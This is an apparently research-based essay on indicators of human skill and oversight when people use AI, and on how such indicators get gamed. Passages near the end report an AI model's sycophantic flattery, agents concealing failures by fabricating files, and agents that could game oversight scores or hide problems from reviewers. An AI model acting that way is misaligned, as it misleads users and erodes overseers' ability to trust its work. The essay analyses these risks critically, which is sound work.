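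The evidence about message counts comes from later in the course, when everyone had both tools. Among 148 students, every extra 100 chatbot messages went with a third exam score 3.02 points lower (interval 0.36 to 5.67 points lower), after adjusting for second exam scores, confidence near the start of the course and use of the feedback tool. The relationship is weak, with a standardised coefficient of −0.18, so the message count explains at most about 3 per cent of the variation in exam scores beyond what the other measures explain.

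The confidence ratings show that message counts partly reflected help-seeking. Among students with the same score in the second exam, each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale went with 39 per cent fewer messages. More confident students also did better in the third exam. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence, but they measured it only once, after the first exam. A student who stopped following the material in the weeks before the third exam would have sent more messages and then scored badly, and the earlier measures wouldn't have picked up the difficulty.

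By a rough calculation, nearly half of the association Chen and colleagues found could remain after adjusting for an earlier exam, even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose three-quarters of the variation in exam scores reflects real ability, ability has a correlation of −0.35 with the number of messages, and the standard deviations are 15 points for scores and 90 for message counts. Among students with the same earlier score, every extra 100 messages would then go with about 1.4 fewer points. Adjusting for confidence as well should reduce this difference, while students who struggled only with the newest material would increase it.

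Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, though they acknowledge that unmeasured differences among students may have contributed to the result. The randomised comparison would be a better basis for that advice, but it found no significant effect on the exam. It also tested the chatbot and the feedback tool together, so it can't show that the chatbot was worse. More requests to the feedback tool were associated with slightly higher exam scores, but this could easily be due to chance.

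### Time spent working alone

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) compared two indicators in one experiment: the number of times people asked an AI for help and the share of time they worked before asking. The 124 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. They took a short test without AI, practiced for 20 minutes, then took another test without AI.

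During practice, some participants could spend a small number of points to have a simulated AI show them the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned people to a low price, a high price or no AI. The AI was always right, so nobody had to judge whether to trust it.

People who never asked for help placed 3.86 objects correctly per minute in the final test, compared with 3.42 for those who did. When Wu and colleagues used performance during practice to predict performance in the final test, they overestimated people who had asked for help by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated the others by 0.15.

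Some of these people may simply have been better at puzzles, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate ability at the start from improvement. It treats accuracy and speed in each test as two imperfect signs of an underlying ability. Each person's ability in the final test is their ability in the first test plus a change, and the expected change is

change = a + b × first ability + c × share of time working alone

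For each practice puzzle, the share of time working alone is the time before the first request for help divided by the total time, or 100 per cent if the person didn't ask for help. Each person's share is the average over the practice puzzles. The estimate of c, which relates this share to improvement, was 0.125, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for a larger share of the time tended to improve more. For someone of average ability, working alone for one more minute out of 20 went with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final test.

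When the researchers replaced this measure with the number of requests, the estimate was almost zero. They conclude that the amount of independent reasoning people keep doing matters, rather than how often they use AI. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for requests runs from −0.122 to 0.124, so the data are compatible with a harmful relationship about as strong as the helpful one for time alone. Using time alone instead of requests reduced squared errors by only 3 to 4 per cent in predictions for people left out of the fitting.

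The model also can't rule out the help-seeking explanation. If two people do equally well in an eight-minute test but one then finds the practice puzzles confusing, she will ask for help sooner and improve less, whether or not the help harmed her. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship need not be causal.

The price of help was random, so comparing the price groups avoids this problem. People with cheap help made 6.67 requests on average, against 3.33 for those with expensive help. They improved by 1.32 objects per minute, compared with 1.66 in the expensive group and 1.95 in the group without AI. The difference between cheap help and no AI is significant only by a lenient standard. The difference in speed on the final test is clearer, as the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle while the other two groups took 87 and 92 seconds with similar accuracy. Cheap help probably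 slowed learning somewhat, but a difference between price groups doesn't show that an employer could identify slow learners by counting their requests.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers seems to give stronger support for counting AI use. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 people who had used AI on more than 40 per cent of the practice puzzles with 24 non-users who had similar scores in the first test. In the final test, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.15 of six objects correctly, while the non-users took 78 seconds and placed 4.99. Lighter users did about as well as the non-users matched to them.

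Matching people on a short first test is known to mislead if heavy users are weaker solvers in general, because some of those who match an average non-user will have been lucky the first time. Their scores will fall in the final test whatever effect the AI had. Heavy users do seem to have been weaker. Among people whose AI revealed three positions at a time, those with low scores in the first test asked for help on 37 per cent of puzzles, against 22 per cent for those with high scores. Access to this AI, which the researchers assigned at random, didn't significantly lower scores in the final test on average.

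### The same use of AI, opposite results

People in the puzzle experiments could ask for only one kind of help. Chatbot users can ask for an explanation of an idea or for the whole job to be done, and two randomised experiments suggest that which they ask for matters a great deal.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to complete programming tasks with a code library they hadn't used before. The study had 52 participants, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Some had an AI assistant and the others coded by hand, and then everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary from Anthropic, the AI developer with which Shen and Tamkin are associated. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a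 skill people need to check code written by AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that access to the assistant reduced what people learned in that session, but any particular AI user did not necessarily know less. The AI group scored 0.738 standard deviations lower on average. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from that group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 30 per cent of the time.

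*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* also describes six patterns of AI use. Developers who delegated all of the coding worked somewhat faster but learned less about the library. In three of the patterns, developers stayed mentally engaged and learned about as well as they might have without AI. These patterns look like promising indicators, but the developers chose how to use AI, and someone who already understands the subject may be more likely both to ask a conceptual question and to do well on the quiz. The groups were also small. If half of the 52 developers had AI, each pattern describes about four people on average.

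Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI while learning improved students' later performance without it. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a test without AI. The students who had been given access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

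Students with AI access broke the rules more often on the test behind the first result, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

The researchers used the chat logs to classify 49 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32 per cent as having it do the work for them. Those who worked with the AI kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later, and their unaided essays tended to be better. Those who had the AI do the work had written better essays with it, but that improvement disappeared when they wrote without it.

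This result is among the most encouraging for inferring capability from conversations, because students were classified from their first session and the outcome was measured a week later. But the students chose how to use the AI, as Shen and Tamkin's developers did, and the groups are again small, with perhaps 35 students of the first kind and 23 of the second. One version of the help-seeking problem looks less serious here, since students with low grades weren't noticeably more likely to use AI.

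The two experiments count against any indicator that records only whether or how much someone used AI, because AI users were on average weaker than non-users in one experiment and stronger in the other. Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and the average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to occur where the AI could do the practice for the learner. In one experiment, high-school students who had practised with a standard chatbot later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in an exam without it.

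### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested a skill closer to oversight, finding errors in code. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them without AI. Participants didn't know this test was coming.

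Programmers found 88.5 per cent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 per cent in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. After adjustment for experience and other differences, they needed 32.5 seconds per error in their own code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code. Every participant worked in all three ways, so weaker programmers choosing to use AI can't explain these differences. However, the test measures how well people understood a particular piece of code, not how well they could program without AI.

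The screen recordings allow a direct check on one possible indicator, how much people visibly do to verify their work. Of the 35 participants, 25 ran the supplied tests on their own code and 27 ran them on AI-assisted code. The researchers saw no obvious differences in the other checks either. A manager watching these recordings would have had no reason to think that people understood one program less well than the other.

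Participants' own ratings were more informative. Before the test, they rated how well they understood each program on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per error. General questions about confidence can be unreliable, and these ratings may have done better because people were rating a program they had just finished. Still, 18 of 33 participants gave both of their programs the same rating.

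In an analysis they hadn't planned, Oertel and colleagues looked for signs of poor understanding in how people used the chatbot. They measured how much of the final code had appeared in the chatbot's answers and how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. Participants who scored high on both measures took longest to find errors. People who described themselves as more experienced with AI were also slower, by about 35 per cent for each point on a five-point scale.

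This result needs confirmation from a larger study. It comes from 35 people with one AI-assisted program each, and weaker programmers may copy more because they don't know what else to do. Skill mattered a lot in this test: in the main analysis, each extra point of self-rated coding skill was associated with 37 per cent less time per error. The chatbot was a small model running on the researchers' own computers, and when they gave it only the task description, it failed one of the three tasks every time. Copying from a stronger model might be less revealing, because there would be less to fix.

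| Study | Indicator | Criterion without AI | Sample | Result | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot messages | Next exam | 148 students | 3.0 points lower per 100 messages | Struggling students ask more |
| Wu, Belem and colleagues | Requests for help | Final puzzle test | 124 adults | No clear link with improvement | People who get stuck ask more |
| Wu, Belem and colleagues | Share of time working alone | Final puzzle test | 124 adults | Slightly more improvement | People who get stuck ask sooner |
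| Wu, Yao and colleagues | Heavy use of AI | Final puzzle test | 24 heavy users, 24 matched non-users | Slower and less accurate | Short first test used for matching |
| Shen and Tamkin | Pattern of AI use | Quiz | About half of 52 developers | Three of six patterns preserved learning | Abler people may choose those patterns |
| Contractor and Reyes | Asking for explanations or for finished text | Test and essay a week later | Roughly 60 students | Lasting gains only with explanations | Students chose how to use AI |
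| Oertel and colleagues | Copied code and copied prompts | Errors found in own code | 35 programmers | Slower with more of both | Weaker programmers may copy more |

In every row, people chose for themselves whether to do what the indicator measures. To find out whether that behaviour causes the later result, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by letting only a random half of the students ask for finished text.

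### Skill loss without an indicator

Several well-known studies measure how people's skills change after they use AI, but they don't show that the change could have been detected in a log. *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* (Liu et al., 2026) covers mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. According to a summary by Wu, Belem and colleagues, AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they gave up sooner and did worse alone. If this is right, a school has reason to worry about how its pupils practise, but it would need further evidence before treating a long chat history as proof that a particular pupil had lost the ability to work alone.

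The best-known example from professional work is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate in these unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after their clinics introduced AI.

If the doctors lost skill, they would be missing about a fifth of the cases they used to find. But the study was observational. The two periods had different patients, and fewer of those in the second may have had adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier, or less careful in examinations where they knew the AI was off. Contractor and Reyes describe the results only as patterns consistent with deskilling.

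Even if AI caused the whole fall, comparing average detection rates from two periods doesn't validate an indicator. Researchers would have to show that doctors who relied on the AI in a certain way, such as looking only where it drew a box, had a larger drop in unaided detection rate than their colleagues. From the two averages alone, a hospital couldn't tell which of its doctors needed practice, or whether all of them did.

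### Performance when the AI gives bad advice

Some organisations may care more about how well people perform when the AI is wrong than when it is unavailable. Shaoshan Liu proposes a Resilience Stress Test, which compares people's performance before and during a known problem with the AI. Liu tried the method on five public datasets with 1,074 participants in total. Most participants had answered before seeing the advice, so the data can also show how performance under bad advice relates to unaided performance.

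The chess data give the clearest result. A hundred people judged moves in 30 positions with advice from an AI, and the quality of the advice changed after the twentieth. For one group, the share of good advice fell from 80 to 20 per cent. These people had made good final choices 69.6 per cent of the time in the ten positions before the change. In the next five positions they managed 20.8 per cent, and in the last five 32.8 per cent. Liu summarises this as the average share of earlier performance that people kept:

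(20.8/69.6 + 32.8/69.6) / 2 = 0.385

As a placebo check, Liu looked at the choices people made before they saw the advice. The bad advice shouldn't have affected these, and they showed no comparable drop. The participants seem to have been as good at chess as before, but their final scores fell by more than half. Anyone who judged their skill by their final choices would have concluded that it had dropped sharply.

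In a trip-planning study of 258 people, final accuracy under wrong advice ranged from 20.9 to 72.1 per cent across six versions of the task, but the accuracy of people's first answers had varied in much the same way. The complexity of the task seemed to make a large difference to final accuracy (p < 0.001), but its effect was no longer significant after Liu adjusted for the first answers (p = 0.119). Without that adjustment, bad advice would have appeared to do more damage on some kinds of problem than on others. On average, accuracy was 47.3 per cent before the advice and 45.7 per cent after it.

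Final answers under bad advice were only weakly related to unaided ability in the chess study, but followed it closely across the versions of the trip-planning task. An office can tell which task its own work resembles only if it records first judgments.

The third dataset concerns calibration, or how well people know their own performance. In a logical-reasoning study of 249 people, some participants took a tutorial meant to improve their self-assessment. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14. The tutorial may not explain all of that fall, because people selected for an unusually bad estimate tend to make a better one next time. The tutorial had no detectable effect on how often people ended up with the right answer when the AI was wrong (an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −8.9 to 6.0),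 though a modest benefit is still possible. Training reviewers to judge their own performance better may therefore not help them catch more errors.

In an art-judgment task with 244 people, those who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (correlation −0.419, interval −0.518 to −0.309). Knowledge of art helps in both cases, so if final accuracy under wrong advice mainly measured knowledge, the correlation should have been positive. The negative correlation suggests that accuracy under wrong advice mainly measured a general reluctance to change one's answer. The correlation was stronger, at −0.613, when the measure under wrong advice was the change from first to final answer, which leaves out much of the difference in knowledge.

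The relationship was weaker among 223 people who judged skin conditions and had an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology. Experts may be better at telling good advice from bad, in which case they would lose less by resisting bad advice. They also generally changed their minds less. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent in the art task. They switched so little in either direction that it is unclear from the data whether they were discerning or just stubborn.

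These results are useful for comparing groups, but not for scoring individuals. Suppose everyone in the art and dermatology studies had a one in two chance of getting each of their five cases right where the advice was wrong. About 38 per cent would still score at most 20 per cent or at least 80 per cent, and would look very fragile or very resilient by luck alone. The chess study had only ten positions after the change, too few to show whether people would eventually have recovered.

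Liu also examined the datasets while developing the method, so the results don't show how well it would perform on new data. None of the tests measured people's later work without AI, so the first answers are the only evidence of unaided performance.

Liu suggests that future studies include more cases with wrong advice so that they can measure individuals reliably. The benefits office would need roughly 100 such cases to estimate one reviewer's accuracy on them to within about 10 percentage points, and collecting that many would take months if the AI were very accurate.

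## What happens when an indicator becomes a target

Most people in the studies that compared indicators with unaided performance had no reason to make their indicators look good. Chen's students, for example, gained nothing by sending the chatbot fewer messages. If the university had announced that heavy users would lose marks, some students would probably have switched to a different chatbot, and the message count would have predicted their exam results less accurately.

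In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships broke down once central banks tried to use them to control the economy. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong, because exam grades are targets and employers still learn something from them. How useful an indicator remains depends on how targeting it changes its connection with capability. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

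### Four ways to lose the connection

The regressional form of Goodhart's law appears whenever someone selects people on an imperfect measure, even if everyone is honest. Suppose that, among a company's developers, lower offloading scores correlate at 0.3 with greater unaided skill. The company promotes a developer whose offloading score is two standard deviations below average. If the relationship is linear, her expected skill is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, because factors other than skill, such as a generous deadline, account for most of her unusually low score.

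In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. If 10 per cent of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 8 per cent of them may well be catching more errors than one who overrides 2 per cent. But a reviewer who overrides 40 per cent isn't better still, because at least three-quarters of her overrides must reject correct recommendations.

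The causal form arises when the indicator and the capability are correlated but changing the indicator doesn't change the capability. Weak programmers may have high offloading scores because they get stuck. If their company blocks the AI on Fridays, their scores will fall, but they won't get better at programming unless the extra practice teaches them something.

In the adversarial form, people know about the target and have aims of their own. If the benefits office requires every reviewer to override at least 5 per cent of recommendations, a reviewer who is below the quota can reject a few correct ones on trivial grounds to meet it.

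Reviewers, their employers and AI developers can all distort an indicator. An employer may want good figures to show a regulator, and a developer may train an AI system on the same figures. A reviewer can change what she clicks, her employer can change how it counts the clicks, and the AI system can change the work it shows her.

### Students who clicked through the hints

Designers of tutoring software met this problem more than twenty years ago. Their programs gave increasingly specific hints, the last of which contained the answer, and students could move on once they had entered correct answers. Some students clicked through to the last hint or tried numbers until the program accepted one. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called this "gaming the system". In the classrooms they observed, students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students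 with similar prior knowledge who never did. Other off-task behaviour, such as chatting, was much more weakly associated with learning.

Correct answers had become the students' target, and a correct answer from a student who gamed the program was no longer evidence of understanding. Gaming was a more useful indicator, at least while nobody penalised it. But Baker and his co-authors found in related work that some students who gamed the program still did well on the test, so a teacher couldn't assume that a student who clicked through the hints had learned nothing.

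### Points for using less help

A teacher might respond by rewarding students who use less help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 adults in Britain who practised fraction arithmetic. Four groups had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request, and a fifth group had no AI. Everyone did ten practice problems, then took a six-question test without AI.

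In two of the groups with AI, a correct practice answer earned 10 points if the person had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Two groups received feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. One group had both the points scheme and the feedback.

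| Practice condition | People | Used the assistant at least once | Problems with a complete answer requested | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 69% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 67% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for less help | 138 | 61% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 53% | 10% | 64% |

People who asked for complete answers to more of the problems did worse on the test. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of problems offloaded this way was associated with 32 per cent lower odds of answering a test question correctly. (Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.) A school that saw this correlation might reasonably decide to reward pupils for offloading less.

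The points cut the odds that someone would ask the assistant for any help on a given problem by 61 per cent (odds ratio 0.39, interval 0.23 to 0.66). But they didn't detectably improve test performance, and the estimate was towards worse performance (0.76, interval 0.50 to 1.18). Feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer (0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51).

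It is tempting to treat this as a demonstration of Goodhart's law, in which a reward improved the indicator and left the skill unchanged. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The points reduced the average share of problems offloaded only from 18 to 15 per cent. Even if the whole correlation between offloading and test performance were causal, a fall of three percentage points would raise the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only

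(1/0.68)^0.3 ≈ 1.12

This is inside the interval for the effect of the points, so the experiment can't rule out that the correlation is entirely causal. Offloading barely changed, so the test had little to detect.

There are other reasons to doubt that the correlation is mostly causal. Taken literally, it implies that a person who requested every answer would have about 2 per cent of the odds of an otherwise similar person who requested none (0.68 to the power of ten). Someone with a two in three chance of answering correctly would drop to about one in 25. Missing nine practice problems is unlikely to have so large an effect on adults who learned fractions at school. Maier and colleagues adjusted for people's confidence in doing the task without AI but had no earlier test of their arithmetic, and they acknowledge that prior ability may explain part of the association.

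The feedback result is encouraging but uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, as they had said they would before collecting the data. Under the two-sided tests most researchers use, both effects of feedback fall just short of significance (p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06). People who received feedback also did only about as well as people who had practised without AI.

Comparing the two interventions is more informative, although the researchers hadn't planned it. By a rough calculation, the interventions' effects on the test differ by about 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly unlikely by chance. Their effects on offloading differ by only 0.6 standard errors. An employer who saw only the offloading figures would have little reason to prefer feedback to points, yet people who received feedback seem to have learned more.

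One possible reason is that the points also discouraged useful help. Requesting guidance did not reduce anyone's points, but people in the points groups also seemed to request it less often (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.46 to 1.02). Feedback barely changed how often people requested guidance. People with points but no feedback also reported more mental effort than people with feedback, so they may have struggled with problems where guidance would have taught them something.

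The experiment was a weak test of deliberate gaming because the points weren't worth any money. Solving a problem alone earned ten times as many points as requesting a complete answer, so people who cared about points should have requested one only when their chance of solving the problem alone was below one in ten. People without AI solved 68 per cent of the practice problems, so such requests should have been rare. The group with points but no feedback still requested complete answers on 15 per cent of problems, which suggests that many of them didn't care much about the score. If money or a grade had depended on the score, more people might have consulted another chatbot on their phones.

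### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) reports an experiment in which people had a stronger motive. Almog hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". For each of 50 images, they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then switch to it. A human-resources specialist would score their work, and a better score improved their chance of being rehired at double the pay.

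For a random third of the workers, the specialist would see only the share of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI assistance.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
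|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the worker and the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in first answers is well within chance, so making reliance visible changed how much people seemed to rely on AI but had no detectable effect on how well they could do the task alone. When they disagreed with the AI, workers whose reliance was visible kept their own answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the others, so a manager who judged independence by how often workers overrode the AI would have rated them higher.

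Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible gave worse final answers because they rejected good advice along with bad. Per 50 images, they switched to the AI's answer about two fewer times and made just over one more mistake. To check whether they had become more selective, Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This reduced the hidden group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3 points. The visible group's extra rejections were therefore about as useful as rejecting advice at random.

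Almog explains the behaviour with a simple model. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever she is less sure of her own answer than the AI is of its answer. If she expects the evaluator to penalise reliance, she should switch only when her confidence is below

the AI's confidence − the penalty

where the penalty is the amount of accuracy that, in the evaluator's eyes, makes up for one more unit of reliance.

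Almog could estimate this penalty because some rehired workers later took the evaluator's role. They earned more if the person they were paired with answered accurately, but still gave lower scores to people who relied on AI. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, and each extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. To get the highest score, a worker who expected this penalty from a specialist would have had to keep her own answer whenever she was at least 49 per cent sure of it (0.85 − 0.36). If she was 60 per cent sure, for example, she would have rejected the answer of an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time.

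Almog tried to reassure some workers by telling them that the specialist evaluating them already knew about their good record, but this made no detectable difference. The experiment lasted about half an hour and the specialist was a stranger, so people in long-term jobs may behave differently. But the specialist had instructions to consider only accuracy, and most managers' criteria are less clear. If visibility had an effect here, an ordinary dashboard could plausibly have a larger one.

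### Counting tokens

The same model predicts the opposite distortion when evaluators reward reliance, because people will then accept AI help that makes their work worse. Several technology companies have recently given staff this incentive by counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that managers at Meta and Shopify had started to consider AI use in performance reviews. A Meta employee built a leaderboard, since taken down, that awarded heavy users titles such as "Cache Wizard", according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*.

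Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* cites a Financial Times report that staff were running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. The company said the counts didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that managers looked at them. Employees gamed a ranking called KiroRank in the same way. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that the inflated activity also raised Amazon's computing costs, and that a senior vice president told staff not to use AI for its own sake.

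Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* adds that a group of employees built KiroRank informally, and that Amazon said the ranking was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. People inflated their scores even though the ranking had no official reward.

By July 2026, companies were becoming less willing to reward heavy AI use because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). In October, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers but didn't give up the metrics entirely, a compromise described in Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). The guidance warned that treating token consumption as a performance target can drive up costs, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets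 Risk Backfiring* (2026).

These reports rely heavily on anonymous employees, and none estimates how many people inflated their counts. But they do show that people will manipulate such a number when colleagues and managers can see it.

The employers used token counts as a sign of productivity, but the same logs could also supply indicators of independent judgment. An engineer who runs agents on pointless tasks to win a title will look heavily dependent on AI by any measure of how much work she delegates, though she may be one of the best programmers in the company. A researcher who later used those logs to study skill loss would need to know about the leaderboard.

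### What an employer can do to its own figures

Employers have reasons to improve the figures too, particularly if a regulator reads them. The ICO asked for reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI. An employer could respond by giving reviewers more time and real authority, as the regulator wants, or by telling them to disagree more often. The Polish managers who discouraged overrides lowered the override rate by instruction, and other managers could raise it the same way.

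The detection rate is harder to fake by instructing reviewers, but the office chooses which errors to seed. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of obvious errors and 30 per cent of subtle ones. If half of the seeded errors are obvious, her expected detection rate is 60 per cent. If nine in ten are obvious, it is 84 per cent, and a regulator who didn't know how the errors were chosen would think the office much safer.

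The office could also choose a convenient definition. One log of 1,000 claims gave an over-reliance rate of 58 per cent by one published formula and 8 per cent by another. A manager could report the lower figure without lying, and may sincerely believe that it comes from the better formula. Selection can also inflate the office's results by accident. If the office pilots five versions of its software and reports the detection rate of the best one, some of that version's advantage is probably luck and will disappear the following year.

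*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a person who oversees an AI shouldn't benefit when its output is approved. The same reasoning applies to measurement. If the manager who is accountable for the detection rate also picks the seeded errors, she has a reason to pick ones that are easy to catch.

### Training an AI on people's reactions

Training an AI system on what users accept or approve can distort an indicator without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal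 that had been holding sycophancy in check.

A trial with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The trial was a poor safeguard because it depended largely on the same kind of user reaction that had helped cause the problem. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

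Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar loop in AI agents that ask people to approve their plans. A tired reviewer approves quickly, especially if the plan is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review less likely. This is an argument in a position paper, not an experimental result. Some evidence supports parts of it, including research they cite in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, but the paper doesn't show the whole loop operating in a deployed agent.

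Such training could also change a reviewer's detection rate while her skill stays the same. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes a month, half of them obvious and half subtle. A reviewer catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, so her detection rate is 55 per cent. The developer then trains the AI on her rejections, which eliminates the kinds of mistake she caught and creates no new ones. That leaves 5 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones a month. She still catches 90 per cent of the obvious mistakes and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, but her detection rate falls to 28 per cent.

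The office is better off, because about 33 mistakes a month now get past her instead of 45. A manager who saw only the detection rate would think she had stopped paying attention. The result would be worse if training also taught the AI to disguise its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, and suggest that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems from her.

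Developers could also train agents on signals other than approval. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest using the offloading score to train agents that discourage overreliance, though they leave this for future work. The aim is sensible, since rewarding an agent only for finishing tasks doesn't encourage it to leave any of the work to the user.

But an agent could lower the score without helping anyone think or program better. In the earlier example, a developer took 7 steps where the imaginary workflow had 12, for a score of 0.42. If the agent made her click through three confirmation screens, and the software counted these as her own unaided steps, she would have taken 10 steps against an imaginary 15, and the score would fall to 0.33. The agent could also learn to describe its work in ways that lead the scoring model to generate a shorter imaginary workflow.

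Even an agent that reduced offloading without gaming the score could do harm if it discouraged people who were using AI to learn, and developers can't identify those people from the score alone. A developer who wants to train agents on the score should first check, with a test taken without AI, that people who use those agents become more capable than people who use agents trained without it.

### Defences

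Combining several indicators helps when cheating on one shows up in another. A reviewer who rejects correct recommendations to meet an override quota will have many wrong overrides, and a specialist who re-decides twenty of them will probably notice. But measuring review time as well as the override rate provides little protection, because the reviewer can leave a claim open during lunch and then reject it for a misspelling. A combination of indicators protects against gaming only if improving all of them at once takes roughly the work the office wants done.

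Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalized deployments", a count of useful AI-generated code. This is probably closer to what the company cares about, but somebody still has to decide which code is useful, and engineers will learn how that person decides.

An employer could also refuse to say how much each indicator counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) showed in an economic model that uncertainty about the weights can lead a worker to spread her effort more evenly, though it also exposes her to more risk. When the indicators cover judgments about AI use, another drawback is that people who are told nothing will guess what looks bad. Almog's workers cut their reliance on AI even though they were told explicitly that accuracy was what mattered. A reviewer who doesn't know the formula will also find it hard to challenge an unfair score. Hiding which claims contain seeded errors is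 much easier to defend, because the reviewer can know what the office expects and still have to check every claim.

The strongest defence against gaming is to check the indicator periodically against a criterion. The office can give reviewers new claims to decide without the AI and see whether those with better indicators still do better. If people have learned to game the indicator, it should correlate less with the test results than it did before. Having a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 47 people, so an office with eight reviewers can't run this check on its own. It would do better to drop the indicator and use the test results directly.

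The tests can become targets as well, but the office often wants reviewers to prepare for them, because a reviewer who practises deciding unfamiliar claims without AI becomes better at deciding claims. Preparing doesn't have this benefit if the test reuses old claims, because she can memorise the answers, or if it covers only the easiest kind of case. A reviewer could also pass once a year and accept every AI recommendation the rest of the year, so the office still needs seeded errors in the ordinary workload.

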